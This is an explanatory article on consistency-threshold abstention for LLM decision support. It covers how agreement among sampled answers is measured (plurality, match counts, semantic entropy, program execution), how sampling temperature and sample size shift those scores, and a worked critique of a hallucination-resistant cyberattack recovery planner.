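# Abstaining when sampled answers disagree: consistency thresholds as a control on hallucination in LLM decision support

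## Hallucination, repeated sampling and the choice to abstain

A consistency threshold is a rule for deciding when to act on the output of a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The system asks the model the same question several times, measures how far the answers agree, and acts only if they agree closely enough. Otherwise it abstains, which means it withholds the answer and passes the case on for human review, testing or further evidence gathering. The rule is meant to limit hallucinations, which are plausible but wrong outputs, in work where a wrong output does damage.

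### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses two sentence openings to show how differently the probability can be distributed. After "Lionel Messi is a", the word "footballer" may get a high probability and "carpenter" a very low one, because Messi probably appeared many times in the training text. After "John Smith is a", no profession stands out, and the probability spreads over many words.

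A setting called temperature controls how the software picks each token. At temperature 1, it draws a token at random using the probabilities the model computed. At any other temperature T above zero, it first raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 70% and 30% become about 84% and 16% at temperature 0.5, and about 60% and 40% at temperature 2. As the temperature falls towards zero, the probability of the top token approaches 100%, so "temperature zero" means always taking the most probable token. Above zero, every token is drawn at random, and one different token early on can change the rest of the answer.

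In principle, temperature zero gives the same answer every time, but commercial services do not guarantee it. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, sent 60 school arithmetic problems to a DeepSeek model at temperature zero, repeated the identical requests, and found one problem on which the answers disagreed. Consistency methods measure how much the answers vary, so they usually set the temperature above zero deliberately.

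### Hallucination, and who acts on the output

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. They explain such errors partly by the fact that birthdays follow no pattern a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of them wrong before any further training. Later training could teach it to answer "I don't know", but most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model tuned to do well on them scores better by guessing. This is a reason to put the decision to abstain in a rule outside the model.

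Recommended actions need their own definition of "wrong". *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) describes a system that plans the recovery of a computer network after a cyberattack. The paper defines an action as hallucinated if it does not reduce the expected time remaining to complete the task, assuming the best possible choices afterwards. Examples include patching a vulnerability that does not exist and shutting down a machine that has nothing to do with the attack. The definition is broad enough to include steps that are useless but harmless.

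How much a hallucination matters depends on whether a person decides what to do with the output, as in decision support, or the system acts on it automatically. Hammar and colleagues return their plan to a security operator, and they suggest that automated response calls for a low hallucination risk while advisory uses can tolerate a higher one. This is reasonable as long as the operator checks each recommendation. If the operator approves every one during a busy night shift, hallucinations will get through just as they would in an automated system.

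### Seven out of ten

Suppose an operator sees alerts that point to an SQL injection, an attack that enters database commands into a website's input fields. The system prompts the model ten times for the next step. Seven of the candidate actions are to isolate the database server, two are to block the offending IP address, and one is to update the firewall rules.

The system now computes a consistency score, which is higher when the candidates agree more. The simplest score is the size of the largest group, here seven. The system abstains because this is below the consistency threshold, which its designers have set at eight.

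The operator therefore sees a notice that the system has no recommendation for this incident and that the operator has to judge it, instead of the recommendation "isolate the database server". The designers have to decide whether to also show the three options with their seven, two and one votes. The list may help an operator who has to decide quickly, but an option with seven votes out of ten looks very much like the recommendation that the threshold was supposed to hold back. When Hammar and colleagues' system abstains, it can instead test the action it would have chosen in a digital twin, a virtual copy of the network, then add the result to the model's prompt and sample new candidates.

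With nine votes the operator would have seen the recommendation, but with exactly eight it depends on the convention. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, let the system answer when the score reaches the threshold. Hammar and colleagues require the score to exceed it, which takes one more vote when the score is a count of votes.

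The count also depends partly on chance. If each sample has a 70% chance of recommending isolating the server, ten samples will contain eight or more votes for it about 38% of the time, so the same incident could pass the threshold on one run and fail on the next.

When the seven were right, abstaining makes the operator lose time working out what the model had already produced. Abstaining also never corrects a wrong answer, although, as Sethi points out, it can raise the accuracy of the answers that remain. Even a very good warning signal may not lead to corrections. In one of Sethi's experiments, a checking procedure reworded the prompt, looked at whether the same answer came back, and drew a replacement if it mostly did not. Its score ranked successes above failures 99% of the time. Yet the system that used this procedure made more than four times as many model calls as a system that took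 the first answer, and it succeeded and failed on exactly the same tasks.

The designers could simply pick a threshold such as eight, but a more careful way is to use a calibration set of past cases with known correct answers. They run the model on those cases, measure how often the system would have acted wrongly at each possible threshold, and take the lowest threshold that keeps errors within their chosen limit. Conformal methods add a small correction for the size of the calibration set, which gives a bound on errors in new cases without assuming any particular form for the data.

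The bound assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Cases drawn independently from one unchanging source meet this condition, but last year's incidents and tonight's may not if the attackers have changed their methods since.

### Knowing, guessing and the premise in between

People who use these methods tend to explain them in terms of knowledge, saying that a model's answers agree when it knows the answer and vary when it guesses. Manakul and colleagues apply this to facts. They say that sampled responses are likely to be similar if a model has learned about a subject, but likely to diverge and contradict one another if it is making things up. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) similarly hypothesize that different correct lines of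 reasoning about a problem lead to the same answer, while mistaken ones are less likely to agree.

A consistency threshold can filter out blind guesses when there are many possible answers. If a model picked birthdays at random, two picks would match about once in 365 tries, and ten would almost never all match, so ten identical dates practically rule out blind guessing. The threshold is much less effective when there are few possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, at least eight of ten random answers would agree about 11% of the time, so a threshold of eight would let through about one in nine pure guesses.

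But ruling out blind guessing does not establish that the model knows the answer. Ten identical dates sampled from the same model show only that it concentrates its probability on one date. Concluding that the date is right requires assuming that wrong answers scatter, which sampling does not guarantee. A model can concentrate just as firmly on a popular misconception, or on a fact that went out of date after its training. Changing the temperature will not expose the error, because temperature sharpens or flattens the token probabilities without changing their order. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, notes that repeated sampling can expose disagreement, but agreement "supplies no independent witness".

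The evidence indicates that agreement among sampled answers is a sign of correctness on average, but that it misleads often enough to matter. *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it token by token. Each 0.1 increase in agreement across runs was associated with about 1.39 times the odds of a correct answer. But on 78 questions, 4.9% of the sample, the models settled firmly on a wrong answer, and on 77 of those all 20 runs gave the same one. An agreement threshold could not have blocked those 77 answers without blocking every answer.

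Better models do not necessarily remove the problem. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), an audit of 265,000 samples on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, found that agreement was a positive but weak signal of correctness. Agreement was more useful for mid-tier models, whose answers still varied, and least reliable for the study's over-confident frontier model.

### Where the idea came from

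The idea of letting a machine decline to answer is much older than language models. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, trace it to papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970 on what became known as the reject option in classification, the task of sorting inputs into categories. The 1970 paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, describes an optimal rule for rejecting. If a wrong answer carries a loss of 1, a refusal carries a loss of c, and the chosen answer has probability p of being right, then answering has an average loss of 1 − p and is better than refusing only when p is greater than 1 − c. With c = 0.2, the example in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the machine answers only when p is above 80%. Requiring eight matching answers out of ten samples is a different rule, because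 the share of matching answers estimates the probability that the model will produce that answer again, while Chow's p is the probability that the answer is right.

According to *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), abstention is attractive in decision support because the machine can leave uncertain cases to a human expert and still save time on the rest. El-Yaniv and Wiener call the approach selective classification. They measure it by coverage, the share of cases the system answers, and by risk, the error rate among those cases, now usually called selective risk. The abstention rate is the share of cases left unanswered. They also analyzed an early rule under which the system keeps every candidate classifier that fits the training examples and answers only when all of them agree. This rule never errs, because their setting assumes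 that the true classifier is among the candidates, so any answer they all give is correct. That assumption doesn't carry over to ten samples from a language model, which may all be wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the approach to neural networks and let the user set the acceptable risk. On the image collection ImageNet, they could guarantee an error rate of 2% with 99.9% probability at almost 60% coverage, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the top five.

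Researchers first used agreement among a language model's sampled answers to choose an answer. Wang and colleagues sampled 40 solutions to each problem and took a majority vote, which they called self-consistency. On school arithmetic, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%. They also noticed that answers with larger majorities tended to be more accurate, so a small majority could serve as a warning. In 2023, SelfCheckGPT used disagreement to detect hallucinations by comparing each sentence of a GPT-3 text with 20 further samples. A year later, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues combined agreement with a conformal method for setting the threshold and tested the result on an early Gemini model. They acknowledged that it cannot catch a wrong answer that the model gives with complete confidence. These results come from models that have since been replaced, so they do not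 show how often a current model repeats its mistakes. In 2026, Hammar and colleagues applied the idea to security planning, where comparing the wording of candidate actions is of little use because two differently worded actions may work equally well. Their score compares the recovery times that the model predicts for each action.

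## Ways to measure agreement among answers

Sampled answers often have the same meaning but different wording, so a system first needs a rule for deciding which answers match, then a way to turn the resulting groups into a consistency score. The common measures differ in both the matching rule and the scoring method, so the same ten answers can pass a threshold under one measure and fail it under another.

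Suppose a system asks a model ten times for the capital of Australia. It gets "Canberra" twice, "It's Canberra" twice, "The capital of Australia is Canberra" twice, "Sydney" three times and "Melbourne" once. Six of the ten answers are right, but they come in three wordings.

### The largest group

Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, call the size of the largest group of identical answers the plurality index. For k sampled answers a₁ to aₖ, it is

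plurality index = the maximum over i of the number of answers aⱼ with aⱼ = aᵢ

where each answer also counts itself. Their system abstains when the index is below τ × k. The number τ is a share between 0 and 1, which they choose using questions with known answers.

If the system compares exact text, the largest group in the example is "Sydney", with three of the ten answers. The system would then pick a wrong answer and underestimate how much the model's answers agree. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the system only compares letters. For short free-text answers, a normalization rule can remove punctuation, capitalization and stock phrases such as "It's" before counting. In the example, this produces groups of six, three and one, so the index is six.

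*Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) uses a fixed normalization rule that does not depend on which answers are correct. Without that restriction, designers could merge different wordings of the correct answer and leave the wrong ones split, which would make the method look better than it is. The paper also shows how much the grouping of wrong answers affects accuracy. In its example, 8 of 20 stored responses are correct, and a system draws nine at random and takes the most common answer. The system is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong responses all agree, and 97.8% of the time if they all differ.

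### Match count

Normalization rules work poorly on full sentences, which can express one answer in too many ways. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use the model itself to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. They give it the question and both answers and ask it to rate the answers' similarity from 0 to 10. Two answers match if the rating is above a cutoff. An answer's match count is the number of other sampled answers that match it. The system selects the answer with the highest match count and uses that count as its score.

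If the model judges every pair correctly, each Canberra answer has five matches, each Sydney answer has two, and Melbourne has none. The score is therefore five out of a possible nine. When the judgments sort the answers into clean groups, the match count is one less than the plurality index. This relationship can fail when the judgments are inconsistent, for example when the model matches A with B and B with C but not A with C.

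Language models can be much more accurate than word-overlap scores at judging whether two answers match. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues hand-checked 100 model answers from a dataset with many long answers. A standard word-overlap score was wrong 45 times about whether the model's answer matched the reference answer. The model's own ratings, with a cutoff chosen on those same 100 cases, were wrong four times.

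They also describe two variants that need less computation. The greedy version generates one answer at temperature zero and counts how many of the random samples match it. If that answer is "Canberra", the score in the example is six out of ten, and if it is "Sydney", the score is three. The expected match count uses a single prompt to ask the model how many of the other answers match, then averages its possible replies, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives "5" a probability of 20%, "6" a probability of 70% and "7" a probability of 10%, the score is 5.9. Fractional scores let designers set the threshold more finely, but this variant needs access to the model's token probabilities.

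### Semantic entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, which measures the spread over meanings instead of wordings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) developed the method further.

The system first sorts the sampled answers into clusters whose members entail each other. Answer A entails answer B if B must be true whenever A is true. The check includes the question, because "Canberra" on its own is not a statement that could be true or false. Kuhn and colleagues used a small language model trained to recognize entailment. When they checked 300 answers by hand, the model was right 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on another.

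Ten answers form 45 pairs, but the system can skip most of them by comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing cluster. In the Australian example, this takes between 12 and 22 comparisons, depending on the order of the answers.

The system then computes

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where the sum runs over the clusters and p(c) is the probability of cluster c. In the discrete version, p(c) is simply the share of sampled answers in the cluster. With shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the three terms are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, and the entropy is 0.90. It is zero if all ten answers have the same meaning and 2.30, the natural logarithm of ten, if all ten differ. Because entropy falls as agreement rises, a system has to reverse its sign to get a consistency score, or set an upper limit instead of a lower one.

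| Measure | Comparing exact wording | Comparing meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Largest group, out of 10 | 3 (Sydney) | 6 (Canberra) |
| Match count, out of 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Entropy, from 0 to 2.30 | 1.56 | 0.90 |

The full version of semantic entropy uses token probabilities. It adds up the probabilities of the sampled sentences in each cluster and rescales the totals so that they sum to one. Farquhar and colleagues found that the discrete version performed about as well, so a system that has only the text of the answers can use that version.

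Published formulas for the entropy differ, which matters to anyone implementing the method. Kuhn and colleagues averaged −ln p(c) over the clusters with equal weights. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that this is incorrect. Farquhar and colleagues instead weight each cluster by its probability. If nine of ten answers agree, the correct entropy is 0.33, but the equal-weight formula gives 1.20 because it gives the one different answer as much weight as the other nine together.

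Semantic entropy and the size of the largest group can also rank the same cases differently. Suppose ten answers split 8–1–1 on one question and 7–3 on another. The 8–1–1 split has the larger top group but also the higher entropy, 0.64 compared with 0.61. With an entropy limit of 0.62, the system would abstain on the question with eight matching answers but act on the one with seven. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues object that entropy describes the whole distribution, so it does not seem directly suited to deciding whether to use one particular answer. This favors using the largest group or the match count when a system has to decide whether to act on its top answer. Entropy is better suited to flagging questions on which the model's answers vary.

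### Agreement by result: programs and database queries

Comparing text is of little use for code, because two programs can do the same job without having a line in common. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, compare what the programs do. For each task, the model writes 64 programs and 64 test cases. Their system, CodeRefuser, runs the programs on the tests and puts programs in the same group if they give identical outputs on every test. It then uses either the share of programs in a group or the semantic entropy of the groups as its score. (Their appendix repeats the equal-weight entropy formula.)

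For example, one program may compute Fibonacci numbers with a loop and another by calling itself. Both return 55 for the tenth number, so they match. But the model may also write a test for position −1, which the task does not define. One correct program might stop with an error, another might return 0, and a third might keep calling itself until it crashes. The system would then put these three correct programs in different groups.

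Zhou and colleagues therefore filter the tests, first removing those on which too many programs crash and then those on which the outputs vary most. Varied outputs can also mean that the model cannot solve the task, so they limit how many tests the second step can remove. Without a limit, the filter could delete every test on which the programs disagree and leave perfect agreement. They counted an abstention as justified if the model had more than a 20% chance of failing three times in a row. With the group-share score, filtering raised the share of justified abstentions for Qwen2.5-Coder from 44% to 73% on a set of 164 Python problems and from 40% to 49% on a larger set.

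The same approach works for database queries. Suppose a user asks how many customers placed an order in March. One query counts the distinct customers in the list of orders, while another checks each customer for an order that month. If both return 412, they agree. A third query might wrongly count orders instead of customers, but it will also return 412 if no customer ordered twice that month. Matching results are therefore only as informative as the data or tests behind them, and the same coincidence can make a wrong query look correct in a calibration set.

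Comparing results also requires that a program always give the same output for the same input, and Zhou and colleagues limit their method to such tasks. Every candidate must also be safe to run. A security team cannot isolate a live server in ten different ways to see which are equivalent, so Hammar and colleagues compare predicted outcomes instead.

### Questions with several right answers

If a user asks for a European capital, the model might answer Paris four times, Rome three times and London three times. All ten answers are correct, but the largest group has only four members and the entropy is 1.09, so a strict threshold would make the system abstain.

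Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note that a matching rule can take the question into account and treat London and Paris as equally good answers. All ten answers would then match. However, a model that applies this rule has to judge which answers are correct, which the score was supposed to help establish. If the model wrongly takes Zurich for the capital of Switzerland, it may count Zurich as a match for Paris.

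Sometimes disagreement shows that the question is incomplete. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the number of jurors in a criminal trial. The accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15, depending on the jurisdiction. Abstaining is useful here if the system also asks the user which jurisdiction they mean.

### Same conclusion, different reasons

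Long answers can agree on the conclusion but disagree on everything else. Ten incident reports might all recommend isolating the database server, while five attribute the incident to an SQL injection and five to a stolen password. The plurality index counts only the conclusions, so it would be ten out of ten. Clustering the full reports by mutual entailment would produce at least two clusters, and probably more, because two reports don't entail each other if either contains a detail the other lacks.

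Which result is more useful depends on what the operator will do with the report. Only the conclusions matter if the operator just has to decide whether to isolate the server, but if the operator also has to close the attacker's way in, a perfect score hides the answers' disagreement about where to look.

One solution is to score each claim separately. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends splitting long texts into single facts, because entropy over a whole text does not show which claim is uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues did this with 21 short biographies written by GPT-4, which contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. Resampling each sentence did not work well, because a sentence about the person's profession might be replaced by one about their family. For each claim, they had a model write six questions that the claim could answer, sampled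 three new answers to each question, and averaged the entropies. This identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. The main source of errors was the question writing, since some questions missed the point of the claim.

### One critical number

Two answers can be almost identical and still differ in the one detail that matters. If six answers recommend 5 mg of a drug and four recommend 50 mg, the system should sort them into two groups. Comparing exact text separates the two doses, and so does checking for mutual entailment if the entailment model detects the difference. A general similarity rating might group them together because nearly every word is the same.

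Pawar and colleagues used a similarity measure of this kind. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped answers whose embeddings were close enough. Across seven datasets, all samples fell into one group on 39% to 99% of the questions that the models got wrong. The share was highest for summaries of financial texts with similar names and nearby figures. Some of these groups must contain the same error repeated, but others may contain different figures that the similarity measure merged, and the percentages don't show how many groups are of each kind. For doses, extracting the number and unit and comparing the quantities is safer, because the system can then match 5 mg with 0.005 g and keep 50 mg separate.

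Answers can also differ in how precise they are. Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and the samples included both "1998" and "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method put them in separate clusters and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. For the biographies, they used a looser rule, under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This fixes the BSkyB case, but "1998" now matches both "1 October 1998" and "5 March 1998", which contradict each other, so the clusters can depend on which answer the system processes first.

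No matching rule handles all these cases, so designers should test theirs on real examples from their own field. Akgul's *The Case for LLM Consistency Metrics in Cybersecurity (and Beyond)* reports a study of almost 3,000 users in which automated consistency measures often did not match people's judgments. Akgul advises security teams to check their measures against human judgments periodically, especially after a major model update. For doses and similar details, experts should do the checking, since a lay reader may also overlook an extra zero.

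### How many samples

Three sampled answers can all agree, split two to one, or all differ. The largest group then contains three, two or one answers, and the entropy is 0, 0.64 or 1.10, respectively. If requiring two matching answers lets through too many errors, designers can only move to requiring all three. With ten samples, the largest group can have any size from one to ten, and there are 42 possible combinations of group sizes.

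Small samples are also more subject to chance. If a model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30%, three samples all agree in 37% of cases, while ten all agree in about 3%. Even with ten samples, the measured share of the more common answer typically misses the true 70% by about 14 percentage points. Reducing this error to 7 points takes 40 samples.

Small samples also underestimate entropy because they miss rare answers. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025), the average entropy of GPT-4o's programs on 175 coding problems rose from 1.22 with 5 samples to 2.23 with 30, and then grew much more slowly. An entropy limit chosen with 5 samples would therefore cause far more abstentions with 30.

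Statistical corrections can estimate how many meanings the sample missed. Pawar and colleagues tested one that multiplies the number of clusters by N/(N − n₁), where N is the number of samples and n₁ is the number of clusters with only one member. In the Australian example, this gives 3.3 meanings instead of three. If all ten answers agree, the estimate remains at one, even if more sampling would have produced another meaning.

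The best number of samples depends on the task. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 were often enough for short factual questions, and Farquhar and colleagues used ten. Pawar and colleagues tried between 3 and 20 and found that ten worked best on average, although the best number varied between datasets. Code seems to need more samples, since both correct and incorrect programs can vary in many more ways than a short answer such as the name of a city.

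### What temperature does to the score

At temperature zero, repeated answers are practically identical, so the largest group is ten, the match count is nine and the entropy is zero. These scores are then almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

Even above zero, the sampling temperature has a large effect on the agreement score. Suppose the answer depends on a single token, and at temperature 1 the model gives Canberra 60%, Sydney 30% and Melbourne 10%. At temperature 0.5, these become about 78%, 20% and 2%. The chance that at least eight of ten samples say Canberra rises from 17% to 62%, although the model itself is unchanged. Agreement rises in the same way when the most likely answer is wrong. *HACK* (2025) found that semantic entropy rated more of the Mistral models' wrong answers as certain at temperature 0.5 than at temperature 1.

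The best temperature has varied between experiments. The usual measure is how often a score ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is chance. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5. They explain this as a compromise, because higher temperatures make answers more varied but less accurate. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) found little difference for a small Llama model, whose semantic entropy ranked answers correctly about 82% of the time at temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Pawar and colleagues tested a classifier that combined agreement with token probabilities, and found that the effect of temperature depended on the dataset. When they raised it from 0.5 to 1.2, the classifier's ranking accuracy fell from 70% to 46% on ambiguous questions but rose from 63% to 71% on questions that required combining several facts.

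A threshold may stop working at another temperature even if the ranking of questions by agreement stays the same. For example, a lower temperature can raise agreement on every question without changing their order, so that many more questions pass a threshold of eight. Designers therefore have to calibrate the threshold with the same temperature and number of samples that the system will use in practice.

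### Token probabilities and the cost of sampling

A language model computes a probability for every token it writes, and these probabilities could be used to score an answer without generating several and comparing them. One problem is that the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 90%, an answer of three tokens has a probability of 73% and one of 20 tokens has a probability of 12%. Averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities reduces this effect, but Kuhn and colleagues note that averaging has little theoretical justification.

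Token probabilities also combine uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about the wording. If a model always answers Canberra but is equally likely to use any of three phrasings, each phrasing has a probability of only one third. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy ranked correct answers above wrong ones 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy computed from token sequences without grouping by meaning. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues found that token probabilities did about as well as match counts on short trivia answers but considerably worse on a dataset with longer answers.

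Many commercial services also restrict access to these probabilities. When Pawar and colleagues asked for the five most probable tokens at each step, GPT-5.4 returned only one. Where available, token probabilities can still add information. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) records them alongside semantic entropy because a model may repeat the same wrong answer every time and still give its tokens a low probability. Combining the two measures requires no extra answers, since the system can read the probabilities from those already sampled.

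Sampling ten answers takes ten generations instead of one, and judging all 45 pairs with the same model brings the total to 55 calls. The greedy version with a single judging prompt needs 12 calls, one for an answer at temperature zero, ten for the samples and one for the comparison. A small entailment model needs much less compute to compare answers, so most of the remaining compute goes to generating them. Scoring long texts claim by claim takes still more compute, since the biography method samples 18 new answers for every claim. For code, 64 programs and 64 tests can require 4,096 program runs per task.

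*Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) cites the added complexity and delay of repeated calls as a reason to train models to check their own answers instead. Generating the samples in parallel can reduce the delay, but not the cost. For a few serious incidents a day, 55 calls per decision may be a minor expense. A system that sorts thousands of alerts an hour may have to use a cheaper measure, or sample repeatedly only for alerts that could lead to a damaging action.

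## Agreement among recommended actions: planning the response to a cyberattack

Hammar and colleagues have the model forecast how long recovery would take after each candidate action, and their system treats the candidates as consistent if the forecasts are close together. They use forecasts because matching the wording of the actions or running every one is impractical on a live network.

### The task and the definition of a wrong action

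The system receives a text description of a network along with its security logs, and must produce a sequence of actions that makes the network secure and operational again. In one test case, the CryptoDefense ransomware has infected a Windows XP server, which keeps contacting the attackers' machine. The reference plan has six actions: disconnect the server and block its traffic to the attackers, check the network for other infected machines, copy the server's drive as evidence, wipe the drive, upgrade all servers to an operating system that still gets security patches, and restore the data from a backup.

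These actions match the six goals of a full recovery: containing the attack, assessing its scope, preserving the evidence, evicting the attacker, hardening the system against a repeat, and restoring services. Some incidents need fewer actions. In a denial-of-service attack, which floods a network with traffic, a single filtering rule can contain the attack and evict the attacker.

Written as a formula, Hammar and colleagues' condition for a hallucinated action aₜ is

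E[Tₜ₊₁ | a₀, …, aₜ] ≥ E[Tₜ | a₀, …, aₜ₋₁]

where Tₜ is the time remaining at step t and E is the expected value, assuming the best possible choices from then on. Their experiment measures time in actions. In the ransomware case, six actions remain at the start. Disconnecting the infected server leaves five, so it counts as progress. Shutting down an unrelated mail server leaves six, or seven if someone has to turn it back on, so it is a hallucination.

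The definition sets no minimum for progress. An action that lowers the expected time from 6 to 5.9 is not a hallucination, so a plan can contain no hallucinations and still be much longer than necessary.

Applying the definition exactly requires knowing how the recovery would continue after each action, which nobody knows during an incident. Hammar and colleagues checked by hand which actions in their calibration set were hallucinations, but in use the system has to rely on the model's own forecasts.

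### From candidates to a consistency score

At each step, the system gives the model the incident description, the progress so far and the earlier actions, and samples N candidates for the next action. The same model then forecasts how much time would remain after each one.

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu had already built a planner that makes such forecasts by simulation, described in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*. For each candidate action, the model predicts which of the six goals the action would achieve, proposes a next action, predicts its effect, and continues until it predicts that all six goals will be complete. The planner averages the lengths of several simulations for each candidate. It then picks the candidate with the shortest average and never abstains.

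They proved that this planner avoids hallucinations if at least one candidate is sound and the model predicts the effects of actions accurately enough. The required accuracy is very high. Suppose that no recovery takes more than ten actions, in reality or in the model's forecasts, and that every sound action shortens the recovery by at least one action. For the guarantee to hold, the model's probabilities for what happens next must differ from the true ones by a total of less than 1/220, or about half a percentage point. The researchers suggested using a conformal abstention method to improve their error bound.

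The newer system adds this abstention. It computes the score

λ = exp(−β × V), with V = (1/N) × Σ (Tᵢ − T̄)²

where Tᵢ is the forecast for candidate i, T̄ is the average forecast, and V is therefore the variance of the forecasts. The constant β determines how quickly the score falls as the forecasts spread out. The score is 1 if all forecasts are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart.

The system abstains if the score is at or below the threshold γ. Otherwise, it picks the candidate with the shortest forecast and breaks ties at random. In their experiment, Hammar and colleagues used three candidates and set both β and γ to 0.9. They chose γ using 100 cases in which the selected action was a hallucination, so that at most 5% of such cases should pass on a single attempt.

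### How close the forecasts have to be

With these settings, the score exceeds 0.9 only if the variance is below −ln(0.9)/0.9, or about 0.117, which is a standard deviation of about a third of an action.

| Forecasts, in actions remaining | Variance | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 1 | Act |
| 10, 10.33, 10.67 | 0.07 | 0.94 | Act |
| 10, 10, 11 | 0.22 | 0.82 | Abstain |
| 10, 12, 11 | 0.67 | 0.55 | Abstain |
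| 5, 11, 11 | 8 | 0.0007 | Abstain |
| 5, 60, 120 | 2,206 | 0 | Abstain |

Hammar and colleagues use the forecasts 10, 12 and 11 to illustrate a model that rates all three actions as effective, with similar estimates for each. They contrast these with forecasts of 5, 60 and 120, which represent a confused model. But their own threshold would make the system abstain in both cases.

If the forecasts are whole numbers, three candidates can pass only when all their forecasts are identical, because the smallest possible difference lowers the score to 0.82. Three candidates that pass are therefore tied, and the system picks one at random. With eight or more candidates, one forecast could differ from the rest by a single action and the set would still pass.

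Averaging several simulations produces fractions, which makes the rule less strict. With three simulations per candidate, the number used in the earlier planner's main experiment, forecasts come in steps of a third, and the set passes if the highest and lowest differ by no more than two thirds of an action. However, chance still affects an average of three simulations. If the simulated recoveries follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one action, three identical candidates would pass only about 41% of the time.

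The score also depends on the unit of time. Forecasts of 2, 2.1 and 2.2 hours score 0.99, but the same forecasts in minutes score almost zero. Anyone who adapts the system to measure real time instead of actions therefore has to choose β again. Even in a fixed unit, a difference of one action has the same effect on the score whether 2 or 20 actions remain.

### Equal forecasts do not mean equal actions

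Hammar and colleagues justify the score by arguing that a model that contradicts itself is more likely to be hallucinating. But the score compares only forecasts of how many actions remain, so it cannot detect a contradiction between the recommended actions. For example, one candidate might be to disconnect the infected server immediately, and another to leave it connected so that the team can trace the attackers. If the model forecasts five remaining actions after either one, the score would treat the two as perfectly consistent.

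This is not necessarily a flaw. If both actions really lead to an equally fast recovery, the system can pick either one, and the next prompt will include its choice so that the rest of the plan can follow from it.

The problem is more serious when the candidate actions are equally useless. Suppose six actions remain and the model proposes patches for three vulnerabilities that the network does not have. If it correctly forecasts that six actions will still remain after each patch, the score is 1 and the system recommends one of the patches. All three are hallucinations by the researchers' definition. The forecasts are enough to show this, but the system compares them only with each other, not with the number of actions remaining beforehand.

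Accurate forecasts can also cause an abstention. Suppose the model correctly forecasts that one candidate would leave five actions and the other two would leave eleven each. The model has identified the best action by a wide margin, but the score is 0.0007. Comparing forecasts helps the earlier planner most in this situation.

Whenever three candidates pass the threshold, the shortest forecast is therefore less than half an action below their average, so choosing that candidate is hardly better, by the model's own estimate, than choosing at random. The forecasts still determine which sets of candidates pass and which action the system tests when it abstains.

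A designer could fix some of this by changing the score. Hammar and colleagues point out that their error bound holds for any consistency score and the score can include extra constraints, such as keeping services available to customers. One useful constraint would require the chosen action to shorten the forecast compared with doing nothing.

### What happens after an abstention

When the score is too low, the system collects feedback from the digital twin or a security expert on the candidate with the shortest forecast. It then samples new candidates until a set passes. This is called in-context learning because the model uses the feedback in its prompt while its parameters stay the same.

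In the case with forecasts of 5, 11 and 11, the system would test the first action and might find that it works. With this result in the prompt, the model will probably propose the same action three times in the next round with similar forecasts, so the set would pass. The published algorithm always requires a new set of candidates to pass, even after a successful test. But a test in a faithful copy of the network is better evidence than agreement among samples, so the system could carry out the action as soon as the test succeeds.

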